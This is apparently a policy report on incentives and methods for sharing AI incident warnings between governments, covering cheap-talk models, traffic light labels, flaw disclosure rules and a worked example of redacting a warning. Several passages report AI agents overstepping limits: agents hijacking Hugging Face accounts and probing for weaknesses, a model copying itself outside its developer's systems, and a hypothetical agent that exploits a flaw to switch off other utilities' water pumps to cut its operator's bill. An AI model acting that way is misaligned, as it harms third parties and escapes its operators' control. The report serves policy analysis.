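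The 2007 draft also suggests a way to restart unravelling. Countries cannot prove they are safe by publishing negative test results, because these are easy to fake. But if the WHO offered to audit countries' disease surveillance, safer countries would request an audit to escape precautionary sanctions. Those that refused would look riskier, so more of them would request one. Auditors with access to AI companies' logs could in principle help a government prove it had no incidents to hide.

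African meningitis reports fit the model fairly well. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* finds that after stricter vaccination rules for pilgrims gave countries more to lose by reporting, the number of countries reporting fell much less in the "meningitis belt", where outbreaks are common and nobody would have believed a sudden claim of no cases. The study also compares meningitis reports with measles reports, because the policies did not concern measles. In that comparison, the fall in meningitis reporting after 1988 is only borderline significant, but the rise after countries could get vaccines by reporting remains clear. The evidence that rewards encourage reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that expected losses deter it.

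### Why recipients may not believe or use a warning

Unlike the salesman in Milgrom's model, a government can lie. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies messages that the recipient cannot check, which economists call cheap talk. It finds that these messages convey more information when the sender and recipient have more similar goals.

Suppose one government knows how dangerous an incident is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The recipient wants to match its response to the danger, but the sender always wants a response 10 points stronger, perhaps to slow down a rival's industry. The sender would exaggerate any exact number, so the recipient would not believe it. The sender can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 30. The recipient then responds at the middle of the reported range, which is 65 or 15. At a true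 danger of 30, the sender wants a response of 40, exactly halfway between the two, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted a response 25 or more points too strong, no message would be believable.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that when one side's gain is always the other's loss, no message between them is informative. The interests of the United States and China are not completely opposed over an escaped AI agent that could start a war, because both would lose. Their interests are closer to completely opposed when one asks the other to stop training a model. A rival's warning is therefore most useful if the recipient can check it and act on it without giving up an advantage.

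Rival companies already show this kind of distrust. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that after Anthropic warned about Mythos in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

Even an honest sender loses influence if its warnings are often wrong. Suppose disconnecting a hospital network costs $5 million and prevents $40 million in damage if an attack is coming. If one warning in five is right, officials should disconnect the network, because doing so prevents an average of $8 million in damage. If only one in ten is right, the average falls to $4 million, less than the cost of disconnecting, so they should wait for confirmation. The risk of false alarms also discourages senders. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, a country that reports a nonexistent outbreak suffers sanctions and gains nothing from medical help.

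Governments can also fail to pass on good information after they receive it. Japanese agencies did not share the American radiation map in 2011, though nothing suggests they distrusted it. Rewarding warnings more or punishing silence would not have fixed that.

Governments also have an incentive to rely on others' monitoring. Suppose a system that detects rogue agents costs $10 million a year and is worth $4 million a year to each of five countries. It is worth $20 million to them together, but none would buy it alone. Disease surveillance has the same problem, because countries deciding how much to spend on it tend to ignore the deaths they could prevent abroad. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, the WHO therefore subsidises surveillance. Sweden could detect Chernobyl's fallout partly because it had already paid for air filters to monitor weapons tests. Few countries have an equally good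 reason of their own to build an AI testing institute.

### How well the model fits the cases

The simple model explains the financial cases well, since governments lose little by sharing tips about private customers and a lot by sharing warnings about their own banks. China's advance notice of its missile test in 2024 also fits, because the United States would have seen the launch anyway.

Others were likely to trace the ruthenium cloud to Russia, but Russia lost little when they did. The risk of detection encourages a government to speak only if discovery has consequences.

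The model also explains why the United States was open about the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. According to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, the State Department passed the nuclear regulator's reports to many countries, including Ireland and Venezuela, which were considering nuclear power. The accident was already world news and had released negligible radiation, so sharing the lessons did the United States little further harm.

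But the model works poorly when a government does not know what happened. Soviet leaders at first received a report that the fire at Chernobyl was out, and in July 2026 OpenAI itself did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Changing a government's incentives does not directly give it the missing information, although it may lead officials to ask more questions.

South Africa also fits the model poorly. The travel bans that followed Omicron should have made disclosure less likely, but the country's scientists soon reported two more variants. The model leaves out people like them, who can publish regardless of what their government prefers.

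The model also assumes that governments do not want to be caught staying silent, but sometimes a government wants its silence to be noticed. After the balloon incident in 2023, China openly declined the American defence secretary's call as a protest. A greater reward for answering might even have strengthened the protest.

The UK AI Security Institute's decision to publish an account of its own test is harder to explain, because few outsiders could have worked out that a government test had attacked a software project. The institute may have valued a reputation for candour more than it minded the embarrassment. But almost any disclosure can be explained this way after the fact by assuming a large enough benefit.

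Some harms also have no single moment when a government could decide to issue a warning. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten incidents and scenarios. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that reacts to such harm would trigger constantly, so they suggest reporting abnormal changes in its rate instead, as banks do with fraud losses.

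### Weak detection and competitive loss in AI

Most serious AI incidents resemble the hidden incident in the worked example. OpenAI's agents were hijacking user accounts on Hugging Face and probing the site for weaknesses as early as May 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), but the public learned of this only in September. If an incident is discovered after four months, a government that kept quiet about it may be embarrassed, but a warning would come too late to prevent the break-in.

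Often nobody sees the whole event. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a developer who notices that a model has helped a user with a biological weapon but cannot see what the user does next. Police in another country might see suspicious purchases without knowing about the model. With only part of the evidence, both may think it is not worth reporting.

Issuing a warning also has an unusual drawback in that it can help a competitor. Ding uses a mathematical model of two AI laboratories to study this. If one laboratory finds a danger and publishes a warning, others can protect themselves, but its rival may infer that the first laboratory has made a technical advance and speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose most from this, so they stay silent more often. Ding notes that OpenAI began work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough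 elsewhere, which suggests that companies react to signs of progress.

Ding's numerical example is invented, but it shows how rewards can backfire:

| | Modest reward | Large reward | Modest reward and a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they find | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that do so | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | 61% | 100% | 8% |
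| Risk of an accident, compared with no warnings | Slightly lower | Higher | Lowest of the three |

A larger reward for sharing warnings produces more of them, but it also makes the rival speed up every time, and the extra risk from the race outweighs the protection the warnings provide. A confidential channel works better because advanced laboratories can use it to alert the people who need to act without alerting the rival.

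The model concerns companies. Governments, unlike companies, answer to people who could be hurt, and they do not usually train frontier models themselves. But a government that sees its AI companies as a national asset will share some of their fears. If the United States told China that an unreleased American model could shut down power stations, China might both protect its power stations and spend more on matching the model. The United States would see that extra spending as a drawback even if China used the warning responsibly.

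In the simple model's terms, outsiders are unlikely to discover an AI incident, and a government stands to lose a lot by disclosing one. Some governments also benefit less from disclosure than others. Kenya might gladly disclose an incident in return for expert help, but the United States and China have plenty of experts and would gain little from that offer. The governments that know most about dangerous models are therefore the hardest to reward for sharing.

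### Voluntary sharing or a duty to warn

The best argument for relying on voluntary sharing is that a duty to share adds little when nobody can check whether a state has complied. In the hidden incident, a treaty that doubled the loss from being caught would raise the expected cost of silence from $8 million to $16 million, still far too little to make the government speak. Helping those who report and protecting them from retaliation work even when detection is weak. The meningitis vaccine scheme is a real example. Ding's model also supports voluntary warnings. A laboratory that receives no outside reward warns only if it expects the protection to outweigh the added danger from the race, because it would suffer from an accident too.

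That result is limited because it covers only the warnings that laboratories choose to send. The same model predicts that the most advanced laboratories will withhold more. It also assumes that the sender bears part of the harm, but a government may bear none when one of its companies endangers people abroad. Voluntary sharing may therefore produce many useful warnings about ordinary failures but few about the most dangerous AI models.

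The strongest argument for a duty to warn is that it can help even without a penalty. It requires governments to collect information, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance. It also makes warnings routine. An official who must report any emergency shutdown of a model does not have to persuade a minister that a particular shutdown deserves a call, and the recipient has less reason to read the report as a confession or a political move. *Underwriting the Agent Economy (2026)* argues that voluntary systems are unlikely to make developers share near misses that could damage their reputations. It recommends following the example of cybersecurity, where governments began to require disclosure of data breaches with California's SB 1386.

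One objection to a duty to share warnings is that it needs a clear trigger. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies (2026)* points out that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. For instance, a model might copy part of itself outside a company's systems but still be unable to act alone, and officials could argue for days about whether that counts. A narrow trigger avoids this argument but gives governments an excuse to withhold warnings about anything it doesn't cover. The cybersecurity example also involves rules within states, which are much easier to enforce than rules between them.

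Governments should require AI companies to report serious incidents and near misses that are easy to recognise, because they can enforce such a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* recommends combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling (2026)* favoured legal safe harbours to make coming forward less risky. Between governments, a binding duty makes sense only for a few clear-cut events, such as an emergency shutdown. For other events, making it less damaging for a government to share a warning will probably achieve more than making it illegal to withhold one.

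Governments may be more willing to accept a wider duty after a disaster, but they should not count on it. The Option Space compared past crises and found that international agreements were more likely when harm had crossed borders, its cause was clear, and a suitable institution and solution already existed. An AI disaster might well cross borders without a clear cause. Chatham House therefore recommends drafting agreements in advance. Negotiators did this for limits on refrigerants called HFCs, completing a full draft years before governments were ready to adopt it in 2016.

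## What can be shared without giving away secrets or capabilities

A government risks less by sharing a warning if it leaves out the parts that would most help a rival or an attacker. The table divides what a warning could contain into seven kinds, roughly from least to most sensitive.

| Content | What the recipient gains | What the sender risks |
|---|---|---|
| That something happened | A reason to put staff on alert | Embarrassment and awkward questions |
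| Its effects | A sense of how urgent it is and what damage to look for | Revealing which hospitals or companies were poorly protected |
| Protective steps | A way to reduce harm at once | Hinting at how the attack works |
| The model involved | The chance to find out who uses it and cut it off | Lost sales for a national company, or confirmation that a secret model exists |
| The method | The ability to recognise and block the same behaviour | Imitators |
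| The underlying weakness | The ability to repair it or look for it elsewhere | Attacks on anyone who has not repaired it |
| The model's internals, such as its weights | The ability to investigate the cause independently | Theft of the model and help for a rival's research |

Sharing protective steps usually gives the most benefit for the least disclosure, because a recipient can follow them without knowing why they work. But an instruction to switch off remote access in a particular program also shows attackers where to look for a flaw, and AI has made such hints more useful to them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos Preview, given a program and a short instruction, reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests the guesses and returns a working attack with little human help.

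The order can vary by case. If anyone can already buy access to a model, its name is of little use to an attacker, but the developer may lose customers if the name is published.

### Two rankings of what to share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes two tests for information that the British and American safety institutes might give the international network. Does it include a company's confidential information? If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable models or endanger national security? If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it by default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still tell a trusted ally. The results fall into three groups:

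- Share by default: definitions of an AI incident, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, and lessons about running an institute.
- Decide case by case: unfinished safety research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed test methods, and the results of tests on released models.
- Keep for trusted allies: reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies, test results for unreleased models, access to those models, and their weights or training data.

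The second test is hard to apply because knowledge that makes AI safer is not always clearly separate from knowledge that makes it more capable. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers need techniques that bring out its full abilities, and the same techniques would help someone misuse it. Leaked test results can point a rival towards research it had not considered. Safety research also tends to make models more reliable, and therefore more useful. But some safety knowledge is easy to separate, such as a definition of an AI incident, which doesn't help anyone build a better model.

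Under Thurnherr's scheme, the network could freely share the definition of an incident but could share hardly any detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies, since these could show thieves how to steal a model. The network's members have behaved in much the same way. Thurnherr adds that less detailed reports might be shareable and that future work should use finer categories.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider the harder case of rivals such as the United States and China. They rate four areas of work on four risks:

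| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as incident standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Methods for verifying claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
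| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that protocols and verification are easier areas for cooperation than evaluations and infrastructure. These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and they cover joint technical work rather than live warnings. Protocols score well largely because they contain what everyone already knows. Two rivals could therefore agree on an incident form at little risk, but they would still face all the difficult choices when one of them had to report an incident.

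Thurnherr would share infrastructure by default, meaning testing software such as Inspect, which Bucknall and colleagues also consider fairly safe. They give infrastructure a higher risk rating because they also count shared computing clusters, which a rival could use for its own purposes or tamper with.

In an encouraging example from the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Governments can share some lessons from responding to AI incidents in the same way. For example, a government can explain that cancelling an AI agent's passwords stopped it without explaining how the agent works.

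### Originator control and the third-party rule

Originator control is the main rule for exchanges between intelligence services, which also call it the third-party rule. According to *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, the rule limits how recipients may use information and whom they may share it with.

Suppose Britain tells Canada how an AI agent broke into a bank, and Canada wants to warn Norway:

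1. Britain sends the report and states what Canada may use it for.
2. Canada asks Britain for permission to tell Norway, and says which parts Norway needs.
3. Britain checks with its own source, which may be an American company.
4. Britain agrees, refuses or writes a shorter version for Norway.
5. Norway accepts the same limits before it receives anything.

The limit on use may matter as much to companies as the limit on sharing, because Canada could not use the report to fine the developer unless Britain agreed. But each request for consent takes time, and an AI agent can do a lot of damage while officials wait for a company's lawyers. Governments could avoid most of the delay by agreeing in advance on who else may receive a report, much as Egmont members do when they name further recipients in a request.

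### The traffic light protocol

Cyber defenders use a simpler system of labels called the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the current version.

| Label | Whom the recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| Red | Nobody else |
| Amber+strict | People in the same organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
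| Green | Others in the same professional community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

The sender decides who should receive the information, picks the matching label and puts it at the start of the message. The sender can add further limits, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows must ask the sender first.

Amber suits many warnings between governments. A national cyber agency's "clients" can include the organisations it protects, so an agency in Norway could pass an amber warning to the hospitals it serves. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says an agency that does this should relabel the warning as amber+strict, so that the recipients do not forward it. An agency may also use restricted information to protect others without showing it to them. For example, it could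 block an attacker's server for every hospital in the country without telling them why.

Under the guide, listeners should assume that they may repeat information to anyone if the speaker does not mention a label. Someone who gives a warning by phone and leaves out the label could therefore permit unlimited sharing by accident.

The labels depend on trust, because they are not legally binding and do not override the law. They also do not apply to classified information, according to *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A warning based on secret intelligence therefore needs a declassified version before cyber defenders can handle it under these labels.

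### Removing details, delaying release and using an intermediary

To clean a report, officials first separate what they know from how they know it. They keep "an agent is attacking waterworks" and remove any mention of the intercepted message they learned it from. Then they check whether the remaining details still give away the source. If only three people could have known the time of an attack, they remove the time too.

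*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, recommends replacing written accounts with categories broad enough to contain several reports each. Frontier models are difficult to group this way because so few companies build them. Even the description "an unreleased model from a large American developer" could identify the company to anyone who follows the industry. Broad categories are also better for statistics than for urgent warnings, since a hospital warned only about "an agent in the health sector" would not know which agent to block.

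Companies also redact their reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's policy, under which the company may redact what it publishes and may give government agencies the unredacted version. The evaluation marks the policy down for using the word "may". A government that receives only the redacted version cannot pass on what xAI removed.

Another method is to give different people the same information at different times. The people who can repair a flaw learn of it first, then those who need to protect themselves, and finally the public. In October 2026, OpenAI published a five-stage plan for flaws found by AI, based on work with PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the software's maintainers decide who learns first.

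A delay works only if someone can repair the weakness, and repair is less certain with AI models than with ordinary software. A way of tricking a model may keep working after the developer has tried several times to block it. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot recall the copies. In such cases officials need a fixed date for telling others, because waiting for a complete repair could mean never telling them.

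A trusted intermediary collects full reports, compares them and sends each participant only what it needs. Two governments unwilling to show each other their logs could learn this way that the same agent had attacked both. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks better sharing of information and incidents second in importance and considers a dedicated sharing centre for AI as one way to do it.

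In July 2026, the United States launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. It is meant to speed up the discovery, ranking and repair of these flaws (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Any clearinghouse is also an attractive target for spies, because it keeps many unrepaired flaws in one place. Foreign governments may also hesitate to report flaws to one run by a government that hacks.

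### Software flaws before and after the repair

A description of a software flaw is as useful to an attacker as it is to the person repairing the flaw. The description is dangerous until users have installed the repair, after which it is nearly harmless.

Mosk's study of Project Glasswing shows the effect of giving defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of large American organisations so they could search their own software and open-source code for flaws. Compared with Chinese technology companies, which had no access, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the group's flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies, while the number of exploited flaws did not change.

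This suggests that publishing many more flaws doesn't have to help attackers if repairs keep up. But Anthropic chose the participants, and the data do not show whether users installed the repairs. The project also left Chinese and Russian companies, and the people who rely on their software, without this protection. A warning system limited to allies would have the same drawback.

### China's 48-hour rule

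Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of finding them. The rule covers flaws in the products a company uses as well as those it makes (Cary and Del Rosso, *Sleight of hand*, Atlantic Council, 2023). Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may never publish code that demonstrates an attack.

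Some of this is sensible defence, since a government that knows about a flaw can protect its own networks. But many flaws take more than two days to fix, so officials often learn of them while hackers can still use them. The ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and the national cyber emergency centre. The centre's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security (China's civilian intelligence service) and a contractor that has worked for the Chinese military.

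China has enforced the rule. In late 2021, researchers at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of many programs, and told its maintainers. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company because it had not also promptly reported the flaw to the government.

Some evidence suggests that China uses the reports for attacks. In 2022, Microsoft said that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and that the rule was a likely reason. Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, says outright that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that leaked files from the Chinese company i-Soon suggest a separate route, in which flaws found at a Chinese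 hacking contest reached the police ministry.

The rule has also made foreign companies more careful. Microsoft gives security firms around the world early details of flaws in its software so that they can protect their customers. After hackers widely exploited flaws in SharePoint in July 2025, Microsoft investigated whether one of these firms had leaked the details. It then limited early access for firms in countries that make them report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

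Those firms no longer receive code that demonstrates an attack, only a general written description (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* adds that the description arrives at the same time as the fix. This removes most of the risk of a leak, but also the head start that made the warnings valuable to honest defenders in China.

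### Flaws that the United States keeps secret

American government agencies find and buy software flaws, though the government does not force companies to hand over every flaw. Agencies then decide together whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for spying and cyberattacks. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw.

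The U.S. government disclosed 39 software flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, 10 of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The report does not include the number the government kept secret. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that Congress receives fuller figures in a classified report and loopholes let agencies keep some flaws out of the review process.

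Keeping flaws secret can do serious harm to other countries. In April 2017, hackers published attack tools stolen from the National Security Agency. A month later, others used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many users had not installed it. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) cites WannaCry and the NotPetya attack that followed as examples of the risks of keeping flaws secret.

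Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, argues that the American process must change to handle the large number of flaws AI will soon find (Daniel, 2026, *After the Flood*). The case for disclosure is getting stronger, because if a model can find a flaw in an afternoon, a government that keeps it secret can expect others to find it soon.

The EU's approach avoids building up a government stockpile of flaws. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) criticises this trigger because a company can find a flaw, postpone the repair and tell nobody until someone attacks. This gap is real, but a rule covering every unrepaired flaw would give European governments the same temptation that China's government has.

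A government that sends an AI warning has to consider what the recipient's laws require and what the recipient's intelligence services would like to do with the information. If American officials used the planned channel to Beijing, they could send the protective steps and withhold details of the flaw until it was fixed. Chinese officials would have good reason to do the same.

### One warning in three versions

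Suppose a Dutch company tells an AI agent to reduce its electricity bill. The agent discovers that prices fall when waterworks use less power. It finds an unknown flaw in a program that engineers use to control pumps from home, and starts switching off other people's pumps. The Netherlands wants to warn Portugal, where 30 of 200 water utilities use the program. It could send any of three messages:

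- A bare alert states that an AI agent has been switching off pumps at waterworks, and advises keeping staff on site who can run the pumps by hand.
- A cleaned summary also names the program, recommends turning off its remote access, lists the internet addresses the agent used, and gives the expected date of the repair.
- A full report adds the flaw, the agent's commands and logs, the name of the model, and the instructions the company gave it.

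| | Bare alert | Cleaned summary | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities that need to act | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| What Portugal can do | Put staff on site | Also turn off remote access and search logs for the agent | Also look for the same flaw in other programs and test whether other models behave this way |
| Can Portugal check it? | No | Partly, if the addresses appear in its logs | Yes, by repeating the attack on a test system |
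| Use to an attacker | Almost none | Shows which program to search | A ready-made attack |
| Suitable label | Clear | Amber | Red until the repair |

If a night shift costs €2,000 per utility, the bare alert costs Portugal €400,000 a night and the cleaned summary €60,000. After a week of the bare alert, some utilities would probably send their staff home.

The Netherlands could use all three versions, sending the bare alert within an hour and the cleaned summary the same day, and showing the full report to two or three named Portuguese experts. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* favoured a similar division, with general findings for a wide audience and details for trusted technical bodies. They also noted that explaining how a risk arises may be more useful than giving exact figures, which are often more sensitive.

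For most of the utilities, the cleaned summary is nearly as useful as the full report. The exceptions are utilities that use a different program with the same flaw. They would learn of the danger only if one of the experts who saw the full report thought to check.

### Warnings too thin to act on

Officials often remove details one at a time, each for a good reason, until nothing useful is left. One department deletes the program's name to protect its maker, another deletes the addresses to protect a source, and Portugal receives an alert with neither. The sender can check for this by showing the final text to a colleague who has not read the full report and asking what they would do if they received it. If the colleague would only wait for more information, the warning needs more detail.

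Labels can also fail when they conflict with a recipient's legal duties. A company in China that receives an amber warning about a flaw in software it uses may still have to report the flaw within 48 hours. The sender can prevent this only by leaving the flaw out of the warning.

### Secrecy that hides embarrassment

The traffic light protocol lets senders restrict information that could harm an organisation's reputation or operations, which encourages companies to share things they would otherwise keep quiet about. But the recipient cannot tell from a red label whether the sender restricted the information because it describes a dangerous method or because it reveals a foolish mistake.

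Suppose the Dutch water authority had ignored complaints about the pumps for five days. A Dutch minister would want to delete that fact from the warning before any other, but it would not help an attacker, and it would be a useful lesson for Portugal, whose officials might have dismissed similar complaints.

The third-party rule can hide mistakes from a country's own overseers too. *Surveillance by intelligence services* notes that intelligence services use the rule to keep oversight bodies from seeing anything about their cooperation with foreign partners. The German government once withheld some information from a parliamentary inquiry because it had promised the United States confidentiality.

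*Oversight of international intelligence cooperation* reports that Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden do not treat their oversight bodies as third parties, so the third-party rule does not stop overseers from seeing shared intelligence. For AI warnings, officials could record a reason for each deletion, such as an unrepaired flaw, a secret source, a company's confidential information or embarrassment. An overseer with access to both the full and edited warnings could then restore details that officials had removed only to avoid embarrassment. Other governments would have to trust the overseer not to leak, and some would share less as a result.
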